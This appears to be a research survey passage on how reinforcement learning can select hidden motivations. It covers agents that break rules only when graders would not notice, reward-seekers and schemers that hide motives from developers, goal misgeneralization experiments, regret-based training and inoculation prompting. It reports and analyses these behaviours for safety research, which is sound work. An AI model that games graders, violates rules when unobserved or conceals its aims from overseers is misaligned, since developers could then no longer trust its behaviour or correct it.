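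A grader can also judge the outcome correctly but overlook how the agent achieved it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email agent that negotiates for its user and must never disclose private messages. The paper compares a policy that always obeys this rule with a conditional policy, which obeys only where it expects the grader to notice a violation.

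| Kind of episode | Always obeys | Obeys only if the grader would notice | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader would notice a disclosure | discloses nothing | discloses nothing | none |
| The grader scores the episode but would miss a disclosure | discloses nothing, and the deal stalls | discloses, and closes the deal | more reward for the conditional policy |
| Nobody scores the episode | discloses nothing | discloses when it pays | none |

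The conditional policy always earns at least as much reward as the policy that always obeys, and it earns more whenever an unnoticed violation is the only way to succeed. It doesn't need a secret goal to do this, since it may only be pursuing the task its user gave it.

The size of the advantage depends on how such tasks are scored. Baum and colleagues call how strongly training rewards finishing the task, rather than stopping or handing the decision back, "goal pressure". If 2% of episodes can succeed only through an unnoticed violation, and success earns 1 while everything else earns 0, the conditional policy gains an average of 0.02 per episode. If an honest report that the task is impossible earns 0.8, the gain falls to 0.02 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.004.

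They also argue that more data could never settle whether an agent obeys when nobody would notice, because recording a violation means that somebody has noticed it. A disguised test can reveal a violation but cannot establish obedience, because the agent might have recognised the test.

Random audits of real episodes weaken this argument if the agent cannot recognise them, because they sample its ordinary behaviour. Baum and colleagues reply that the rule would still only impose an expected penalty. With 1% audits and a penalty of 50, the expected penalty for a violation is 0.5, so an agent that weighs penalties against gains would violate the rule for any gain above 0.5. This is a separate objection about what the agent learns from the penalty, not what the developers can observe.

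Outcome rewards can easily fail to distinguish an agent that follows a rule against disclosure, and so never considers it, from one that weighs the penalty against the gain each time. Suppose the grader catches every disclosure and deducts 10 for it, and no disclosure in training would gain more than 1. Both agents will disclose nothing and earn the same reward. If a disclosure in real use were worth 50, only the second agent would disclose.

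Baum and colleagues conclude that a reward can teach a rule only as a penalty to be weighed against other rewards, a loss they call "flattening". They allow that something like a true constraint might form inside a network, but hold that nothing in the training objective selects for it. In this example, however, nothing selects for treating the rule as a penalty either, because both agents earn the same reward. Equal rewards support the weaker conclusion that developers cannot tell from the rewards which agent they have.

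### Penalties can change beliefs instead of aims

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) disputes developers' usual expectation that penalising the violations they catch will stop an agent from wanting to commit them, because a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. If the grader misses some violations, an agent that always follows the rules will sometimes earn less reward than one that breaks them when it can get away with it.

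Suppose an agent values a forbidden shortcut at 1 and detection at −5, and believes the chance of detection is 10%. The shortcut's expected value is 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the agent takes it. The grader then catches and penalises the agent several times. Training could stop the behaviour by changing the agent's belief about the chance of detection or by changing what it values.

| What training changed | Value of the shortcut in that situation | Value where the agent is sure that nobody is checking |
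|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Belief: the chance of detection rises to 30% | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 |
| Aim: the value of the shortcut falls to −0.2 | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 | −0.2 |

Either change stops the violations in that situation, so the reward is the same afterwards. But only the change of aim also stops them when the agent doesn't expect to be checked.

The essay's author expects punishment to change the AI's beliefs rather than its preferences, and compares the AI to a prisoner who is caught and punished for several escape attempts. If the guards later died in a riot and the front door stood open, he would leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but did not make him prefer prison. Similarly, a person who buys a bad scone learns that this scone was bad and goes on liking good ones.

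The analogy assumes that the AI already has a settled liking for breaking rules undetected, just as the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him. But a training update changes whichever parameters contributed to the penalised action, which could include those behind the aim as well as those behind the belief. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a possibility that only the belief changes. If that happens, they expect alignment training to change the model's behaviour in fewer new situations.

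Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so training should prefer it. The essay replies that reinforcement learning already teaches conditional preferences, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue, and that simplicity matters only between policies that earn equal reward. Baum and colleagues add that another bias could favour the conditional policy, because language models can already tell from context whether somebody would notice a violation, and training may reuse that ability. The Pac-Man reply works only if some violations in training went undetected and earned reward. Otherwise the two policies have equal returns, and the reward does not favour either.

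### How training selects between two motivations

A simple model shows how a difference in return, or the lack of one, affects which motivation survives. Suppose a network contains a gate. In each episode it acts on motivation 1 with probability p and on motivation 2 with probability 1 − p. Write p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), where ℓ is the logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). If the motivations have expected returns J₁ and J₂, the network's expected return is

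J = pJ₁ + (1 − p)J₂.

Since the derivative of p with respect to ℓ is p(1 − p),

dJ/dℓ = p(1 − p)(J₁ − J₂).

Gradient ascent changes ℓ in proportion to this quantity. If the returns are equal, the gradient is zero for every p, so the expected update leaves the odds unchanged, whether the network began with a 90% or a 1% chance of acting on the intended motivation. Random variation between episodes can still shift the odds, but in no particular direction.

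If the returns differ, the factor p(1 − p) slows the selection of a rare motivation. At p = 1% the gradient is about a twenty-fifth of what it is at p = 50%. Solving the equation gives the number of training steps, each of size 1, that a motivation with the higher return needs to reach even odds:

| Starting probability | Advantage in return | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | about 2,200 |
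| 1% | 0.001 | about 108,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | about 20,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | about 1 million |
| any below 50% | 0 | never |

The reward-seeker gained its 0.05 advantage from faulty tests on 5% of issues. A motivation that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as long, so it matters a great deal how often a network acts on each motivation before reinforcement learning begins.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a network that mixes any number of fixed policies. If policy i has weight wᵢ and return rᵢ, and the network's average return is R̄, the gradient on its logit is wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄). Policies with less than the highest return die out. But equal returns no longer guarantee that the odds between two policies stay fixed, because a worse policy in the mixture can change them.

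Suppose policies A and B both earn 1 and have weights 0.4 and 0.1, while policy C earns 0 and has weight 0.5. The average return is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for A's logit and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for B's. A's logit rises four times as fast, although the two policies earn the same reward. By the time C's weight has fallen to 1%, the odds of A against B have grown from 4 to about 30, only because A started with more weight.

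This effect depends on the update rule. Barzdukas and colleagues note that the odds between equally good policies stay constant under natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first.

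Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. They first trained it on examples of two invented characters answering the same multiple-choice science questions. Alice answered correctly when a question was labeled "Distribution: A" and refused when it was labeled "Distribution: B", and Bob did the opposite. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions with label A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero.

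An outcome reward can select a trait it doesn't measure, such as a way of reasoning, if that trait goes along with correct answers. In another version of the experiment with a similar arrangement of labels, one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Training on label B rewarded only the final answer, but it raised the share of label A questions on which the model reasoned in Chinese from 40% to 95%. The researchers built these policies into the model on purpose, so the experiments don't show that ordinary models contain such clearly distinct policies.

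### What more varied training removes

Training in more varied environments is a standard remedy for a wrong goal, and it works against agents that pursue a proxy, such as the agent that skips tests. If a habit has an independent 50% chance of earning full reward in each of ten new environments, its chance of earning full reward in all ten is 1 in 1,024.

The same remedy does not work against a reward-seeker that correctly works out what each grader rewards. In any environment, the reward-seeker chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, so another agent of equal skill can match it but not beat it. This is also true of the average over any collection of environments. Adding an environment with a correct grader therefore leaves the reward-seeker level with the intent-aligned agent, and adding one with a faulty grader puts it ahead. Højmark and colleagues likewise write that expanding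 the training distribution may fail against reward-seeking.

The argument also applies to the training-gamer, as long as it believes that reward serves its aim. The argument assumes that the agent understands every grader correctly, believes it is in training, and is not penalized for its reasoning. An environment that breaks one of these assumptions can put a reward-seeker at a disadvantage, but further training there gives it a chance to learn.

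Training on more situations can also shift a boundary without removing it. Barzdukas and colleagues gave a model three policies with cutoff years of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each policy answered questions labelled with years up to its cutoff and refused later ones. At first, the model followed the 2024 policy 78% of the time. After training on questions labelled 2025, it followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after further training on questions labelled 2026, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. This was partly built in, because none of the three policies answered 2027 questions, so training could not select one that did.

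The 2025 training is also a small check on the theory, since the 2025 and 2026 policies both answer those questions and so earn the same reward. The 2025 policy was three times as common as the 2026 policy in the examples that created the mixture, and at least about 4.3 times as common (81/19) after training. That fits the prediction that the presence of a worse policy widens the more common policy's lead, but it is only one comparison, and the training method was more complicated than plain gradient ascent.

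### How variety could spread reward-seeking

Varied training may even help reward-seeking to spread. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which an agent reasons about reward in some episodes and relies on local skill, or habits suited to one environment, in the rest. In this model, reward-seeking becomes more likely as the number of environments grows. The rarer it is at first, the more environments it needs to prevail over local skill. When initial frequency and number of environments are plotted on logarithmic axes, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking prevails from those where local skill does.

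A simplified version built on the gate shows where such a line can come from. Suppose one gate controls whether the agent reasons about reward in all N environments, and it starts at a small probability p₀. At first, this reasoning raises the return in each environment by Δ₀. Local skill then improves separately in each environment and closes the gap at a rate λ, so that the gap after time t is Δ₀e^(−λt). Every environment pushes on the same gate, so while p is small,

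dp/dt ≈ N p² Δ₀ e^(−λt).

Solving this equation shows that reward-seeking takes over only if the number of environments N is larger than about λ/(Δ₀p₀). With λ = 0.01 and Δ₀ = 0.2, this takes about 50 environments if the starting probability p₀ is 0.1%, and about 500 if it is 0.01%. With fewer environments, the agent becomes good at each task before reasoning about reward becomes common.

The result depends on reward-seeking transferring between environments better than local skill does. If local skill transferred perfectly, it would also improve N times faster, and the number of environments would cancel out. Many useful skills unrelated to reward, such as arithmetic, do transfer widely. The model also assumes that reasoning about reward helps at the start, which is plausible where graders have exploitable flaws but less so where the only way to pass is to do the task well.

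The model's author lists other unrealistic assumptions, including that every episode either is or isn't reward-seeking and that the two kinds of skill develop independently. He warns against taking the details too seriously and proposes measuring quantities such as transfer in language models built for the purpose. For now, the model supports a hypothesis about the direction of the effect but not an estimate of how many environments a real system would need.

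### Fitness-seekers

Reward-seekers belong to a larger group of AIs that are hard to tell apart by their rewards. Redwood Research calls AIs "fitness-seekers" if they aim at reward, selection by the training process, or something closely tied to either. It argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that applies in every training environment and needs no further plan behind it, and that the related goals are plausible for the same reasons.

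| Type | What it wants | Where it departs from a classic reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | high reward in the current episode | this is the classic reward-seeker |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | high return for the current action | where different actions in an episode receive different returns |
| Deployment-influence seeker | to be the AI that does the work after deployment | where high reward would lead developers to reject it |

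The return on an action at step t is Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, which counts only rewards from that step onwards. If the whole reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, this equals the episode's reward at every step, so the first two types behave identically. If rewards arrive along the way and γ is 0.5, the two types can behave differently. An action that gains 0.2 immediately but loses 0.3 two steps later lowers the episode's total by 0.1, but its return is 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.125. An agent that cares about return on the action takes it, and training by return reinforces it.

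Developers could separate a reward-seeker from a deployment-influence seeker with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the AI control over its own weights and training process in an isolated container. A classic reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers won't deploy it afterward. A deployment-influence seeker should decline so that it can still be deployed. The test makes reward conflict with selection, which ordinary training rarely does.

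The test works only if the AI believes the offer. A reward-seeker that expects the developers to interrupt it and train against the behaviour may also decline. Redwood Research also warns that training against the test could teach a reward-seeker to distrust such offers, or could favour deployment-influence seekers and schemers, which avoid showing the behaviour. Developers who keep training until the warning signs disappear may therefore end up with an AI whose motives are harder to detect.

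One reason to think the other fitness-seekers are more likely than schemers is that a schemer needs additional reasoning, which tells it to earn reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If training never exercises the part about when to stop, that part might disappear and leave an agent that simply seeks reward. Redwood Research notes that this argument does not apply in the same way to deployment-influence seekers, because their willingness to give up reward also goes unused during training. Developers' evaluations may reward that willingness, but they would reward it in a schemer too.

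## Experiments with small agents trained on ambiguous goals

The gate model and the count of the 15 prompts are calculations about what training could select. To see what it does select, researchers train small neural networks on simple games in which two goals earn the same reward, then change the game so that the goals call for different actions. They call it goal misgeneralization when the agent still plays skilfully but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that just gets stuck has lost its skills, which is usually less worrying because it can't do much to pursue any goal.

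### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game whose character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else earns a reward. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward throughout training.

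The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Raw scores can hide that an agent is heading for the end of the level rather than the coin, because it often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, and the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible in their own replication, and the agent earned almost the same reward.

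Langosco and colleagues separated the goals in 2% of the training levels by placing the coin at random, which made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Larger percentages helped further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough to make agents go for coins anywhere in a level.

"Go right" is only a hypothesis about what the agent learned. The coin always lay next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall instead. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The presence of the coin made no discernible difference to these estimates.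 Training on a single reward therefore produced two different proxies for the coin within one system.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. They compare the probability of a run if it comes from an agent pursuing some goal with its probability if it comes from a "device", a fixed table of reactions. On a small grid, runs that headed for the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, while runs that followed one memorised route and otherwise wandered had a probability of about 7%. The researchers scripted these runs, so the result tests the measure but isn't evidence about trained networks. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

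### When two goals tie

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested in a maze containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. Since "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" had earned exactly the same reward in training, this preference must have come from inductive bias.

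Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a proxy if the proxy depends on simpler features than the intended goal or is achieved more often. They think the second reason may explain the results of their experiment with keys and boxes. They compare such cases to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity in CoinRun with very little extra information. Their proprietary method used the training levels and unrewarded recordings from 50 test levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person could then pick the right one by looking at one typical image for each. After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that maximised the average of the two candidates without a human choice.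 This was a company's test of its own product on one game, but it illustrates how little information may be missing, since a single yes-or-no answer was enough to choose between the goals once the method had found them.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

CoinRun's original training levels contained nothing that could distinguish between the two goals. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, training did provide such information, but the agent still learned the wrong priorities.

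The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that initially holds five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gets a reward of 1 for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then collect apples.

Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters. It then kept collecting shields, which were no longer useful, and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

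During its short training episodes, the first agent ate some apples and was rewarded for them, but it was never rewarded for picking up a shield. A person could have worked out from this record that only apples gave reward. But training raises the average return, and an agent that always favours shields loses little reward in 25 steps with monsters around. Evidence that distinguishes two goals therefore has little effect on training unless pursuing the wrong goal also reduces reward.

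Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit the training episodes, from favouring shields only when there are monsters to always favouring them, and place the agent's test behaviour in the middle.

An agent's own progress can create a situation in which two goals lead to different behavior. In another grid world, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. The agent learned continuously in a world that was never reset. At first it was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" required the same improvements. Once it was good enough, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. It could recover because the trees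 still grew back slowly. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, and further learning could not bring them back.

### How rare the separating levels can be

The 2% result from CoinRun raises the question of what share of training levels must distinguish the goals before an agent learns the right one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, with a theorem and with experiments that varied the share from 10% down to 0.001%.

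Their theorem assumes that training finds a policy whose average return is close to the maximum, but not necessarily equal to it. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the maximum. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the maximum, and α is no larger than ε, then training can stop at this one.

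Suppose a share β of the levels in real use separate the goals, and pursuing the proxy on one of them can lower the score by more than C. The same policy can then fall more than βC short of the best score in real use. For example, if α and ε are both 0.01, C is 0.9, and every level in real use separates the goals, an agent could come within 0.01 of the best training score and lose more than 0.9 in real use. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it leaves out inductive bias.

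The main experiment, "cheese in the corner", adapts one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. A mouse on a 13 by 13 grid, where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training levels, the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same place. The agent's test score depends on the separating levels, where the cheese can be anywhere.

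Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, kept producing agents that headed for the corner until about 10% of the training levels separated the two goals. These agents did well on ordinary levels and reliably reached the corner in the test, so they were capable but had learned the wrong goal.

Each training update in the paper used 256 parallel runs of 128 steps, so 200 million steps took about 6,100 updates. With a fresh level for each run, that is about 1.6 million levels. A separating share of 1% therefore means roughly 16,000 levels in which going to the corner could miss the cheese. Even with that much evidence, the agent learned to go to the corner.

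| Game | Intended goal and proxy | Share of separating levels at which ordinary training learned the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | the coin, the right-hand end | 2%, the smallest share above zero that they tried |
| Cheese in the corner | the cheese, the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | the cheese, the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | opening chests, collecting keys | about 10% |

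The threshold varies about tenfold between similar-looking games, so none of these numbers applies to a language model. It also depends on details of the design. In the game with the dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network six identical copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, without changing the reward. They did this to strengthen the network's bias towards the dish, the wrong goal, and make the failure clearer.

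The gate model predicts that with enough training, the policy that earns more reward wins, however small its advantage. The experiments only partly fit this prediction. Running ordinary training for substantially longer on the cheese-on-a-dish task made it only slightly more robust, so longer training alone may be a poor remedy. A developer may not notice the problem from the scores either. If 1% of episodes separate the goals, the average score changes by at most one percentage point, which can take tens of thousands of episodes to detect.

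### Selecting levels by regret

To address this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues change which levels the agent trains on, using its regret on each level, the gap between its return and the best possible return there. Suppose a mouse is 20 steps from the cheese and goes to an empty corner instead. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, the best possible return is 0.999¹⁹, about 0.98, so the mouse's regret is 0.98. If the cheese is in the corner, the mouse's regret is close to zero. High regret therefore identifies the levels on which the two goals conflict, even if no one knows what the proxy is.

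The simpler of the two methods they tested works as follows:

1. Draw new levels from the ordinary training distribution, let the current agent play them, and estimate its regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store, and update their regret estimates as it improves.

A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited levels that have high regret.

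Regret is a better guide than low scores for choosing mazes. In some mazes, walls cut the cheese off completely. An adversary that selects for low scores would choose these mazes, although no agent could learn anything from them. Their regret is zero because the best possible return is zero, so the regret-based methods quickly drop them.

Theory gives a stronger guarantee here than for ordinary training. Suppose training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. The agent can see the whole level, so some policy acts optimally on every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε on any level and on any mixture of levels it meets in use, whatever the share α. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best on every possible mixture has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

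In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method learned the intended goal at a separating share of 1%, where ordinary training failed, and some did so at lower shares. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers computed by finding the shortest path through each maze. It was robust in all three games at every share above zero that they tried, down to 0.001%. By the same arithmetic as before, that is about 16 separating levels out of 1.6 million newly drawn ones. The method found these levels and trained repeatedly on them and their edited copies.

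If training started with no separating levels, the methods could find some only if their edits could create them. ACCEL could learn the intended goal even then, when the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese.

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return on a level, which developers rarely do. A practical alternative is to estimate it as the highest return the agent has ever had on that level, but this estimate can be far too low. In keys and chests, the separating levels have 10 keys and only 3 chests, so the agent seldom achieves a high return on them by chance. The levels therefore seem to have little regret. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Regret-based training also took about twice as long per run, mostly because the agent had to play extra levels to measure its regret.

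These results are encouraging for agents that pursue a proxy, such as the coding agent that skips tests, if developers can generate episodes in which pursuing the proxy lowers the reward. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the separating levels, and they acknowledge that it may be wrong in such rare cases.

Selecting levels by regret could do harm if the grader is faulty. In the earlier example, where 5% of coding issues have wrong tests, the intent-aligned agent has a regret of 1 on those issues and 0 on the rest, so the method would fill the store with the faulty issues. The agent's disadvantage against a reward-seeker could then grow from 0.05 per episode to nearly 1. If the grader is correct, a reward-seeker that understands the grader has no regret on any level, so the method cannot remove it, for the same reason that more variety cannot.

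### Identical behaviour, different inputs

The agents in these experiments behaved almost alike in training, but nobody verified that they behaved exactly alike. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) did verify this for the policies they studied in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They were looking for policies that show the "Rashomon effect", the statisticians' term for models that make the same predictions while relying on different features of the data. The name comes from Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

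In one experiment, an agent drives a taxi on a grid and has to pick up and deliver five passengers, one per job, without running out of fuel. One hundred networks were trained to imitate a computed optimal policy, all on the same data but from different random starting parameters. Because the environment involves chance, watching a few runs could not prove that two networks act alike, so a program worked out every state that each network could reach and the probability of each transition between them. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically, and all 82 were certain to complete the five jobs.

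The researchers then measured how strongly small changes in each input affected each network's output and ranked the ten inputs by importance. The rankings differed between networks. For example, some depended more on the fuel level than on the taxi's horizontal position, while others did the opposite. Gross and colleagues picked five networks with different rankings and had them do more jobs than the five in training.

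| Probability of completing all jobs | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| Network 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimal policy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

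No outcome reward on the five-job task could have distinguished these networks, but on seven jobs one always succeeded and two always failed. A developer choosing among them based on the original task could only have picked at random, which would give an average success rate of 42% on seven jobs.

The five networks also failed in different places. Gross and colleagues built a looser policy that allows, in each state, any action that at least one of the five would take. The allowed actions always include a route to completing all the jobs, even with ten, but majority voting did not find that route with more than seven jobs.

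This experiment is the clearest demonstration that networks can behave identically in training and differently elsewhere, but it concerns skill more than motivation. The researchers measured only whether the taxi finished its jobs, and a taxi that doesn't finish may be driving badly. The networks also learned by imitation, not from reward. The experiment does not show that the rankings caused the differences. The researchers leave the relationship between input rankings and particular changes in the environment to future work, and they note that another way of measuring the networks' internal differences might group them differently.

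### Agents without a concept of a grader

These games show that the ambiguity is real and that inductive bias can resolve it wrongly, but not how often this happens in practice, because researchers designed most of them to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues say this limit applies to many of their own examples.

These experiments also cover only some of the motivations. In the "cheese in the corner" task, the network's whole input is a grid marking the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Nothing in it represents a score, a developer or the difference between training and use. The agent can learn to go to the cheese, like the intent-aligned coding agent, or to the corner, like the proxy-pursuing one, but it cannot aim for the grader's approval or behave well to avoid modification.

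One agent in Shah and colleagues' collection received its most recent reward as an input. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order it had to discover. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing reward, scoring far worse than an agent moving at random. The researchers had not designed the agent to show this failure. An agent aiming at reward would have left the partner after the first few penalties, so giving a network its reward as an input is not enough to make it seek reward.

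That agent had only ever learned about spheres, obstacles and partners. A language model has read a great deal about tests, scores and AI training before reinforcement learning begins, so it could pursue the goal "get a high score" from the start. In the gate model, a motivation that starts at zero never grows, however much reward it would earn, and reward-seeking starts at zero for the agents in the mazes.

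## Experiments that keep the rewarded outcome and change the reasons

With language models, unlike with mazes, researchers can train two copies of a model on exactly the same answers and change only the surrounding text that explains why someone would give those answers. If the copies then behave differently in new situations, the answers alone did not determine what the copies learned.

Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers and no grader scores the model's own attempts. The results are still relevant to reward training because, in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, which doesn't compare attempts, an answer that earns a reward of 1 changes the model just as imitating that answer would.

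### Insecure code with and without an excuse

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the experiment that started this line of work. In 2025, Betley and other researchers fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader bad behaviour.

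Betley's group also trained models on a second dataset with the same insecure code, but in which users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to the same test questions. The group's explanation was that an assistant need not be malicious to give the responses in the second dataset.

### Asking for a behaviour in order to prevent it

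Two groups independently turned this observation into a method, inoculation prompting. A developer has training data that teaches a useful skill along with an unwanted behaviour. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains the model on the unchanged answers, and removes the instruction before deploying the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

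Tan and colleagues then added a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to three training datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained exploits of faulty graders, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour once the instruction was removed. The insecure-code model, for example, still wrote insecure code.

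Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on four tasks with small open models.

| Skill in the training answers | Unwanted behaviour in the same answers | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | hard-coding the answer to the one visible test | more correct solutions and fewer exploits than ordinary fine-tuning |
| Rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews | giving high ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | the best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
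| Finding greatest common divisors | telling the user that their answer is right | most prompts of a suitable kind reduced agreement with wrong answers, usually at a small cost in accuracy |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | being abusive | four of five prompts lowered the harassment score compared with only adding a safety instruction in the test |

In the Python task, every training answer was an exploit. Even so, with two of the four inoculation prompts, the fine-tuned model solved more problems correctly than it had before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues think that it learned from these answers to follow instructions and write valid code without picking up the habit of exploiting. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

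The restaurant task has the same structure as CoinRun. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4, and reviews that didn't always had 0, 1 or 2, so a model could predict much about the rating without judging the sentiment. The researchers reversed this pattern in the test. A sentence in the prompt made the model rely much less on the pattern, but the developer had to know the pattern was false to write that sentence. Training on levels with high regret doesn't require that knowledge, but it does require levels where the two goals conflict.

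### Why the prompt changes what a model learns

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. A simple calculation shows the idea. Let p be the probability that the model shows the behaviour when it sees the training prompt, and let ℓ be the logit of p, as in the gate model. Imitating one example of the behaviour pushes ℓ up in proportion to

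d(log p)/dℓ = 1 − p.

If the model would show the behaviour 1% of the time, the push is 0.99. If the prompt already raises that to 90%, the push is 0.1, about a tenth as strong.

This account predicts that the more strongly a prompt draws out a behaviour before training, the better it will inoculate against that behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. Tan and colleagues also showed that a prompt's effect depends on what the model associates with it. They first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and that another called Alice writes in capitals. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well, and Tan and colleagues don't know why.

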